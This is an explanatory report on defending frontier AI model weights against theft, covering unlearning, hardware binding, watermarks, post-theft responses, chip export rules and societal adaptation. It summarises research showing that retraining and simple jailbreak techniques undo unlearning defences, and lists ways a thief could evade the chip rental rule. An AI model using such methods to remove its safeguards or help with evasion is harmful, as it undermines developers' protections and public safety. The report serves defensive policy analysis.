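Companies often learn what a model can do only by testing the finished version. If they could then remove a dangerous ability, a process researchers call unlearning, they would not have to retrain the model.

RMU does this by disrupting the model's internal representation of a chosen subject, and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), another method from 2024, repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights in an attempt to keep the model refusing afterwards. SEAM, from 2025, links harmful and useful abilities, so that training the model to give harmful answers also makes it worse at everything else.

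Such methods have done poorly in independent tests. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evaluations in which further training recovered more than 88 per cent of the supposedly removed knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report defences that withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test these defences, even the best ones last only several hundred training steps. The longer-lasting defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

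TAR and SEAM can fail even if the attacker does no retraining. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, applied a simple, well-known technique to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They counted a request as successful if any of 96 variants of the technique worked. The technique raised the SEAM-protected model's compliance with one set of harmful requests from 1 to 93 per cent. TAR did better on another set, where compliance rose from 5 to 26 per cent. Both methods aim to stop an attacker from teaching the model harmful behaviour, but in its original training the model had already learned much of what the attacker wanted.

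*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), from the AI company Reflection, is the newest broad test of whether a method can remove one ability from a finished model, survive an attack and leave related abilities intact. None of the methods tested did all three.

In one experiment, researchers tried to remove a model's ability to program in Perl without harming its ability to program in Python or Bash. Changing a single layer cut the model's Perl performance by about half in all five attempts, with little damage elsewhere. But training the model on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance.

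Most attempts to change more layers damaged the model's other languages or produced broken output before they had removed enough of its Perl ability. In one run that changed all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46 to 11 per cent within six training steps, which left almost no safe point to stop training.

Proud and Fram also used RMU to remove facts about geography. The models with the deepest changes became much worse at choosing the right way to complete a sentence, but they still identified every correct answer when asked to confirm or reject each candidate. The facts were still in the weights. Every version also lost more of its other abilities than the researchers' limit allowed.

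A small change to a model's weights can disappear when the developer saves the model. Developers usually train at high numerical precision but store the weights at lower precision, which rounds away any change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight. In two early experiments, the measured effect of unlearning was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than during training. A company therefore has to test the saved file, since that is what a thief would steal.

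Even if a company removed all the information behind an ability from a model, a thief might still restore the ability quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives theoretical examples in which a model without the relevant information recovers the ability in a single training step. In practice, filtered models have relearned slowly, but a company can confirm that its model does so only by testing it, and a thief may try a method the testers did not.

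Some researchers are now working directly on how a model learns. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to make published weights resist learning a forbidden ability later. The method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) has a narrower goal. It does not withstand full retraining, but the developer can reapply the same change afterwards. This could help a company that lets customers retrain a model on its servers, but it is no use once a thief has the weights.

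### Tying the weights to hardware

The third method leaves the model's abilities unchanged and tries to make a copied file unusable without a key. The company encrypts the weights and allows only approved devices to hold the key. Before receiving the weights, a device must prove that it is genuine and correctly configured, a check known as remote attestation. It then decrypts the weights internally and outputs only the model's answers.

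*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two more radical versions. One ties the weights to tiny physical differences between chips, so that the model works properly on only one chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the silicon, which leaves no separate file to steal. But a company that did this would need new chips for every new model, a serious drawback when models go out of date within months.

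Simpler forms of protection already exist. *Tessera* (2026) presents a design for small devices, such as those used in medical diagnostics, that decrypts a model's weights inside the chip only when they are needed. Its developers recovered all the weights of three small models from an Nvidia Jetson board that lacked this protection.

For large models, cloud providers and chipmakers offer confidential computing, which RAND requires at SL4. According to *AI Security Priorities*, these systems were not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable opponents. They depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. *CloakLM* (2026) adds that someone with physical access to the hardware can recover readable weights from an accelerator's memory, even if the chip supports confidential computing.

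*AI Security Priorities* therefore proposes a secure weight module, similar to the devices that RAND recommended developing for SL5. It would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside one sealed unit. The module would have no operating system and none of the many other programs that an intruder can exploit on an ordinary server.

| Part of the module | Purpose | State of development |
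|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose chip | Runs the model but has no general commands that could copy the weights | Not yet built; much harder than existing devices for cryptographic keys |
| Tamper-resistant casing | Detects a break-in and erases the contents | 18 months to 4 years of development, according to leading firms |
| Restricted interface | Limits what the answers reveal about the weights | No established theory to build on |
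| Attestation and key management | Proves the device is genuine and controls who can decrypt the weights | Has to keep working through software updates; nobody has settled who should hold the keys |
| Complete module | Combines all of these | Probably several years from production |

In the agenda's expert rankings, the module came eighth among AI security priorities by importance but missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness. It would also have to be fast. The agenda suggests a target of less than 10 per cent lost performance, and predicts that chip design will be a bigger problem than the security features.

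Hardware binding is a form of prevention as well as mitigation, because it makes a copied file harmless by keeping readable weights out of the thief's hands. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for accelerators with similar protections. If a state obtains the key or breaks open a device, it gets the whole model with all its abilities, as it would if other preventive measures failed. A filtered model would lack whatever knowledge was filtered out, at least until the thief retrained it. A company that expects a state to defeat its defences therefore shouldn't count on hardware binding to limit the damage.

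The module would also protect only finished models in use. Companies need readable weights while they train and study a model, and according to the agenda, current work on confidential computing focuses on running models rather than training them. A thief could instead target the training system, where the newest and most valuable models are. The module also wouldn't stop distillation, which the agenda calls an open problem.

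Casper and colleagues doubt that hardware binding will be useful for open-weight models outside niche applications, partly because few users have the special hardware. That shortage matters less for a company that runs its own data centres, because it could buy the hardware in bulk if someone manufactures it.

### Skills that a company cannot leave out

Filtering seems to work best for facts that most customers never need. The knowledge required for a biological weapon is fairly specialised, and much of it appears in a small share of documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing whole areas of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but that removing narrower scientific topics has been less successful. Filtering out toxic text does not reliably stop a model from producing it, because insulting someone requires no special knowledge.

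Hacking skills are much harder to separate from useful ones. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw first has to find it and understand how an attacker could use it. A model that could not do this would be worse at writing secure software, which is one of the things customers pay for. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defence. Proud and Fram could not reliably remove one programming language without damaging another, which is discouraging.

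The ability to do AI research is even harder to remove. It draws on mathematics, programming and experimental reasoning, and AI companies train their models to be good at all three. A company could remove papers on its own secret methods from the training data, but a model without the general skills would be of little use to the company's own researchers.

General reasoning may also weaken filtering's protection against biological weapons, because a model can apply it to subjects that its training examples barely cover. Anthropic found that distilled models do this. Casper and colleagues likewise ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that a filter classifies as harmless. The experiments on filtering don't settle this, because the models tested were too small to reason well.

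Filtering a model's training data would make a stolen copy only a little less useful to a state or large rival, because the copy would still have the skills they mainly want. Filtering offers more protection if the copy later leaks to terrorists.

Proud and Fram suggest a different approach for tasks that take many steps, such as a cyberattack or a weapons project. A developer might disrupt the model's ability to move from one step to the next while leaving each skill intact. Proud and Fram plan to test this but have not yet done so. The approach may be difficult, because a model also needs to connect many steps to write a large program or run an experiment.

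## What can be done once a model has been stolen?

A stolen copy of a frontier model would keep most of the capabilities that a state or large rival wants, and the model's owner cannot recall it. The owner and its government can still warn likely victims, make the copy harder to use and try to punish the thief. The table lists the steps in order, with rough estimates of how long each takes.

| Step | Who can act | How fast | What defeats it |
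|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the theft | The company; intelligence agencies | Minutes if an alarm sounds, otherwise months or years | A slow theft, or an insider with permission to be there |
| Establish what the thief took | The company and outside investigators | Days to weeks | Missing or altered logs |
| Warn others | The company, then government agencies | Hours, once someone decides to | Fear of embarrassment; laws that don't cover the theft |
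| Identify the thief | Intelligence agencies and security firms | Weeks to years | Hijacked servers and false clues |
| Deny computing power | Governments, chip sellers and cloud companies | Immediately under existing rules, months for new ones | Chips the thief already has |
| Remove copies and punish the thief | Websites, courts and governments | Days for a website, years for a court | A thief beyond the law's reach |

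### Noticing the theft

The company is in the best position to notice a theft in progress, because it keeps the logs and can set an alarm for unusual flows of data. An intelligence agency might learn of the theft by intercepting the thief's messages or finding the model on a foreign server. Otherwise, the first sign may be a copy offered for sale or download.

Nobody has good figures for how often a company would notice. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of detection per day, on the grounds that a careful intruder would keep the risk low. If p is the daily chance and the theft takes t days, the chance of noticing it before it is complete is:

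1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

In the earlier example, a thief who compressed a 1-terabyte model sixteenfold needed 6 days to send it out under one outbound limit and 58 days under a tighter one. If the company had a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day, it would have a 0.6 per cent chance of noticing the faster theft before it finished and a 6 per cent chance of noticing the slower one. With a 1 per cent daily chance, those figures would rise to 6 and 44 per cent. The tighter limit helps a lot, but even with the higher daily chance, the thief would still have a 56 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed.

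This matters because a warning, an investigation or a prosecution cannot begin until somebody knows about the theft. The value of a response plan is roughly:

reduction in expected harm = chance of noticing in time × share of the harm that the response would prevent

If a company has a 40 per cent chance of noticing the theft in time, and its response would prevent half of the harm, the plan reduces expected harm by 20 per cent. If the chance of noticing is only 6 per cent, the same plan reduces it by 3 per cent.

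A response to a theft can make a difference only while the thief's advantage lasts. If the advantage lasts six months and the company discovers the theft after four, it has two months left to respond. Export controls and checks on cloud customers depend less on timely discovery, since they can limit a thief's hardware even if nobody ever discovers the theft.

### Establishing what the thief took

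A company that finds an intruder has to work out which model the intruder reached, whether the copy is complete, and whether the intruder also took the code and keys needed to run it. The first answer may change, as it did after the Fireworks AI breach.

Outbound limits also help here, because they cap how much data an intruder could have taken. At 100 kilobits per second, an intruder could have sent out at most 32 gigabytes in 30 days. That is 3 per cent of an uncompressed 1-terabyte model, or about half of the same model compressed sixteenfold. Without a limit, investigators have to rely on logs, which an intruder with administrator rights may have altered. The company therefore needs a copy of its logs on a separate system.

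Until the company knows more, it has to plan for a complete theft. It also has to protect the version it still sells, because a thief can study the stolen weights to find requests that get past that version's safeguards.

### Warning the government and other companies

The company can warn its government and any cloud provider or supplier the thief may have come through within hours of discovering the theft. Other AI companies that use the same supplier can then check their own systems. But a company may prefer to stay silent, because it could lose customers and face lawsuits if the theft became public.

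Several governments have set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days from discovery (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York's RAISE Act will set a deadline of 72 hours.

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, a company's first report on an incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the two-day deadline applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. After the first report, the company sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

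| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights | 5 days |
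| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, which leaves a large gap. A company that knew a foreign agency had copied its model and was quietly using it for espionage would not have to report the theft under this provision. The EU Code does cover such a theft, but only for companies that have signed it.

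A report to a regulator may not reach the people at risk either. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents, but the summary is anonymized and aggregated. Potential victims would get an earlier warning only if someone in government decided to give one.

These deadlines all start when the company learns of the incident, so the differences between them matter less than they seem to. If a company takes four months to discover a theft, reporting it 12 days sooner gains little. Those days matter more when the thief is about to publish what they took, as the next case shows.

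### What a warning achieved after the theft of the NSA's hacking tools

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a tool called EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Windows to break into computers over a network. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools stolen from the agency. The *Washington Post* later reported that the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft.

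| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May | WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, spreads using EternalBlue |
| 27 June | NotPetya, a more destructive program, uses it again |

The warning gave Windows users 31 days to install the patch before anyone could download the tool, and 59 days before WannaCry. Patched computers were safe from EternalBlue. Without the warning, Microsoft would probably have started work on the patch only when the Shadow Brokers published the tool, leaving every computer with the flaw exposed until the patch was ready. The warning probably protected a very large number of computers, though nobody can say how many.

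WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of hospital trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health service organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, although the health service's own IT body had sent alerts. Microsoft released a free patch for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, only after the attack had started.

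NotPetya came more than three months after the patch and did even more damage, which the White House put at $10 billion. It also spread by using stolen passwords, so a single unpatched computer could expose patched ones on the same network.

The warning came too late for some victims. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that others have linked to China, had begun using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, a year before the patch. Symantec thought Buckeye might have observed an NSA attack and copied the tools from it, so this loss may have been separate from the Shadow Brokers' theft.

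A warning about a stolen AI model would be harder to act on. EternalBlue depended on a flaw that one company could repair, while a capable model can find new flaws in many programs. But the developer would still have the original, and could use it to look for the flaws a thief would find and report them to the people who can fix them. This would take far more work than one patch, and much of it would have to begin before a theft. The hospitals' experience suggests that many organisations would not install the fixes in time.

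### Identifying the thief

Investigators look for clues in the servers an intruder used, the malware left behind and the communications that intelligence agencies intercept. A skilled thief works through other people's computers and may plant false clues. More than a decade after the NSA theft, nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

Governments sometimes name those they hold responsible. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of copying the abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. However, distillers are easier to catch than people who steal weights, who may need to get in only once, because distillers have to send enormous numbers of requests to the victim's service.

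### Forensic watermarks

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that helps a company prove where a copy came from. The company encodes a message by making tiny changes to a secret selection of weights. Each server's copy can carry a different message, so the company could tell which server a stolen copy came from and when it marked that copy.

Brown and colleagues published a test of this method in January 2026. It worked as follows:

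1. They wrote a 128-bit message giving the time and place of origin, and added extra bits so that a decoder could correct errors.
2. They spread these bits across randomly chosen weights in one layer of a small language model.
3. They shaped the changes so that further training would be unlikely to erase them.
4. They trained the marked model on 1.2 million tokens and tried to read the message.

Fewer than 3 per cent of the hidden bits had changed, and the decoder recovered the whole message without errors. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 chip, so a company could mark every copy it makes with little computing time.

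The test provides little evidence about whether the mark would survive a thief's attempt to remove it, because Brown and colleagues did not try to remove it. The training was also very light. In their compression experiments, they used a billion tokens, over 800 times as many, to repair a heavily compressed model. They did not report whether the mark survives such compression and repair, although a thief facing a tight outbound limit would have good reason to use both.

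The company also needs access to the suspect weights to read the mark. It could check a copy that someone publishes or that the police find on a seized server, but not one that a spy agency keeps on its own machines. Even a perfect reading would show only where the weights came from, so investigators would need other evidence to find out who took them.

Watermarks are still worth using. They could reveal a theft that nobody had noticed and help the company find and close the security gap that allowed it. Companies need to add watermarks to the weights before a theft happens.

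### How much hardware a thief needs

A stolen model is useless without chips to run it, so a government can try to keep chips from the thief. Whether this works depends on how many the thief needs.

Running one copy of a stolen model takes few chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a reasonable stand-in for a stolen frontier model, and its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes because most are stored at about 4 bits each. AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its MI355X accelerators and estimated that they had enough memory left for a million-token conversation. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* describes set-ups with 16 GB200 chips or 32 older H200s. The cloud company Hyperstack reports running the model for $64 an hour at its cheaper, interruptible rate, or about $46,000 a month.

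A commercial service needs more accelerators. Northflank, another cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 for production use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips can produce about 400,000 tokens a second from a model with a trillion weights. At that rate, about 20 racks could generate ten pages of text a day for each of 100 million people.

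That assumes steady demand and a model that writes only its answers. Real services have busy hours, and many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run its models in 2025.

### The US rule of November 2026

US export controls long focused on where chips were shipped. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Chinese companies avoided these controls by renting chips in other countries. One supplier, Megaspeed, built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

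The US government has since narrowed these routes. In May 2026 it confirmed that its licence requirement also covers chips for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A further rule, which took effect on 19 November, covers renting. It is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

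Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

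TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or roughly four racks of GB200s.

| Use | Hardware | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Kimi K3 | 8 MI355X accelerators | 3 per cent |
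| Smallest recommended production service | 64 accelerators, if GB200s | 21 per cent |
| Ten pages a day for 100 million people | About 20 racks of GB200s | Nearly 5 times |
| OpenAI's services in 2025 | About 480,000 H100s' worth | Over 600 times |

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports. The US may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or put further licence requirements on them.

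A thief could still find computing power in several ways:

- **Staying below the threshold.** A data centre could run about 37 copies of Kimi K3 for Chinese customers without reaching it. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a customer could also spread its work across unconnected sites.
- **Hiding the customer.** The rule depends on what the supplier knows, and a shell company can conceal who is really renting the chips.
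- **Buying permitted chips.** Since January 2026, the US has reviewed H200 exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, as Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out. Thirty-two H200s can run Kimi K3.
- **Using chips it already has.** China also makes its own AI chips, though this supply is limited.

The November rule also abolished the export classification for model weights, which the US had created in January 2025 as part of a wider rule. This removed little protection, because the US never enforced the wider rule and a thief would not have applied for an export licence.

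### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies can check who their customers are, who owns them and how they pay. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, licences for H200 exports to China already require checks on customers and safeguards on remote access. In principle, a government could require similar checks for every large rental wherever its companies operate.

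Such checks work best on large orders. Eight accelerators are an ordinary rental, and a criminal who uses a stolen account never has to pass a check. A cloud company also can't easily tell which model a customer is running. It would have to inspect the customer's weights, and confidential computing, which can protect an AI company's weights from thieves, is designed to prevent that inspection and could also hide a stolen copy.

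### Which thieves would these controls hinder?

The controls would most hinder a Chinese company that wanted to serve millions of customers with a stolen model, because it would need many times the threshold. They would also slow any company or state that wanted to use the model for large-scale AI research, which could keep its advantage from growing. The controls would work even if nobody had noticed the theft.

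Controls on buying or renting accelerators would hardly hinder an intelligence agency that had stolen a model. It could do a great deal of spying and hacking with a few dozen copies, which would need only a few hundred accelerators. A major power already has that many, and it would be unlikely to run a secret model on rented foreign machines.

A single copy could also be enough for criminals and terrorists. The November rule does not target them, so only checks on small rentals would hinder them much, and these checks would burden very many honest customers. Export controls therefore limit how widely a thief can use a stolen model, but do little to prevent the first serious attack with it.

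### Takedowns, prosecution and sanctions

**Takedowns.** A company can ask websites to remove a published copy, and many sites comply within days. Meta sent such requests after LLaMA leaked in 2023, but people continued to share the weights. Takedowns are more useful against criminals who sell access to a stolen model, because these sellers have to advertise to find customers. Takedowns have no effect on a state that never publishes its copy.

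**Prosecution** works when the authorities can arrest the thief. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer living in California, with stealing the company's AI secrets, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. But he had started copying files in May 2022, almost two years before he was charged. If a theft gave someone a six-month advantage, that advantage would be gone long before charges came that late. The prospect of prison may still deter other employees, who have more to lose than a foreign agency.

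The WannaCry case shows how little a court can do about a state. In 2018 US prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over the attack, but North Korea has not handed him over.

**Sanctions** can cut a company off from foreign banks, customers and suppliers. This is a serious threat to an AI developer that sells abroad or needs American chips, so it might deter a rival company from using a model that its government had stolen. Sanctions would probably do less to deter an intelligence agency, which has no customers to lose, or a government such as North Korea's, which is already under heavy sanctions.

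Both penalties also require evidence. A court needs evidence that can be presented in public, but an intelligence agency may be unwilling to reveal how it identified the thief.

### Threats of retaliation

A government could threaten to respond to a theft by imposing tariffs, expelling diplomats or launching cyberattacks. It might also try to break into the thief's systems and delete the copy, but it could never be sure that no other copy existed.

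States rarely retaliate hard against espionage, partly because they all practise it. In 2015 US officials suspected China of stealing records on some 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said the US would not have hesitated to do the same. A state that expects a similar reaction to the theft of an AI model has little reason to fear retaliation.

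Some evidence suggests that threats can deter theft. In 2015, after reports that the US was preparing sanctions, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye then found far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups than in earlier years. But the decline had begun in 2014, and the US later accused China of breaking the agreement. The agreement also didn't cover spying for national security, which is probably how a government would justify stealing a frontier model.

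A threat may have a better chance of influencing what a state does with its stolen copy. A spy agency loses little by keeping a stolen model secret, and often benefits. A government could therefore warn that it would treat publishing the model, or giving it to a terrorist group, as much more serious than the theft itself. A watermark that survived could help make this warning credible by linking a leaked copy to a particular theft.

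## Can society prepare for a theft before it happens?

A company can warn likely victims or help catch a thief only after somebody notices the theft, but preparations made beforehand don't depend on anyone noticing. A hospital with patched computers and offline backups is better protected against anyone who attacks it with a capable AI model, whether the attacker stole the model, downloaded it or paid for it. Researchers call such changes societal adaptation.

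### The argument for adaptation

Even if a company protects its weights perfectly from theft, a dangerous ability can spread in other ways. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an introductory essay, points out that some developers release models without safeguards, and that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from other models or trick a model into ignoring them.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, builds a strategy on this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and improving safeguards. Toner thinks this cannot work indefinitely, because any given ability quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce, even as training the best model gets more expensive. An ability that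 first requires a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough to build one and every large landowner is a suspect.

The history of nuclear controls shows how much such a regime requires, even under better conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear controls took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them without any scarce material.

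Toner therefore suggests treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Companies can lengthen this period by delaying the spread of an ability, such as by keeping new models private. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the ability earlier, such as through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biology. Toner does not object to using security to delay the spread of models, and she writes that her view is not so different from that of people who want to stop China from stealing American models while defenders get ready.

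Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, provide a more general framework. They define adaptation as reducing the harm to expect from an AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. Their measures act at three points between the ability and the harm. In the case of an attack on a hospital:

- **Avoiding** harmful use could mean penalties that discourage people from attempting the attack.
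- **Defending** against it could mean patches that make the attempt fail.
- **Remedying** the harm could mean backups that let the hospital reopen sooner.

Society would prepare by repeatedly identifying risks, working out responses and putting them into practice. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience. Nobody has a good measure of it yet, although *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to develop one.

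In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan went further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, calling societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast it affects the world. If they are right, much depends on whether organisations can also change quickly enough to defend themselves. Neglect suggests that extra effort could achieve a lot, but it doesn't show that it would. The best evidence on that so far comes from software security.

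### Project Glasswing

In early 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to defenders first instead of releasing it to everyone. Anthropic (2026) announced the programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations had access at first, and in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended access to about 150 more.

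Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks Anthropic and the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic put the partners' total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws. Anthropic thinks the true number is much higher, because only some partners answered its survey. But the total doesn't show how many of these flaws the partners fixed.

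Better figures on fixes exist for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes its progress. The table shows the first figures, from Anthropic's May update and a message on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list, and the latest, from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
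| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The true backlog is probably smaller, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of those flaws may not be real.

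Nearly every step is limited by how fast people can work. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws, and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Maintainers then have to understand each report and write a patch, and in the spring some asked Anthropic to slow down. Unchecked reports slow maintainers further. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes how Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

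Organisations that control their own code and pay people to maintain it are much better at fixing flaws, as Mozilla was. In May, Anthropic said that companies had used a separate tool, based on a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that money and staff for open-source maintainers would now achieve more than a better model for finding flaws. AI can help write patches, but The Hacker News cites research showing that AI-written patches can introduce new weaknesses.

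The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes, using the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger rather than the dashboard's total of 629. He also found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger.

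That doesn't follow, because a flaw that defenders patch before attackers find it will never appear in an attack. The low number is consistent with either a successful programme or a pointless one. Most of the flaws are also still secret. Garrity's point about the emphasis on large totals is better. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) reports that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws with serious consequences. A few hundred patches could therefore matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on which flaws they fix.

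Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a duplicate in the ledger is a flaw that Anthropic itself found twice. Garrity misreads the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. The duplicates are mildly encouraging for defence against theft, because if repeated searches with Claude models keep finding the same flaws, a thief with a stolen copy would probably find many that defenders already know about.

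The project's biggest weakness is its timing. Open-weight models usually lag by four to seven months in hacking. If that holds, they would match what Mythos Preview could do in April between August and early November 2026. The lag may be longer this time, because Mythos Preview was such a large jump. But by 2 November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

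### The August letter and the encryption warnings

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. It begins, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." The signatories expected AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, water plants and other essential services to become far more common within months.

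According to *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Sabin, 2026), the letter's signatories asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and demand better security in what it buys. They also asked governments to pay for defence and share information about threats, and AI companies to give defenders money, training and, during major incidents, use of their most capable models. The companies that signed the letter also build the models that are shortening the time left to prepare. The letter shows that Toner's reasoning has become common in the industry, but Sabin notes that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investment.

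The warnings about encryption were more urgent. Much of the internet relies on public-key encryption, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Security specialists have long expected quantum computers to eventually break the common versions, and have developed replacements called post-quantum cryptography.

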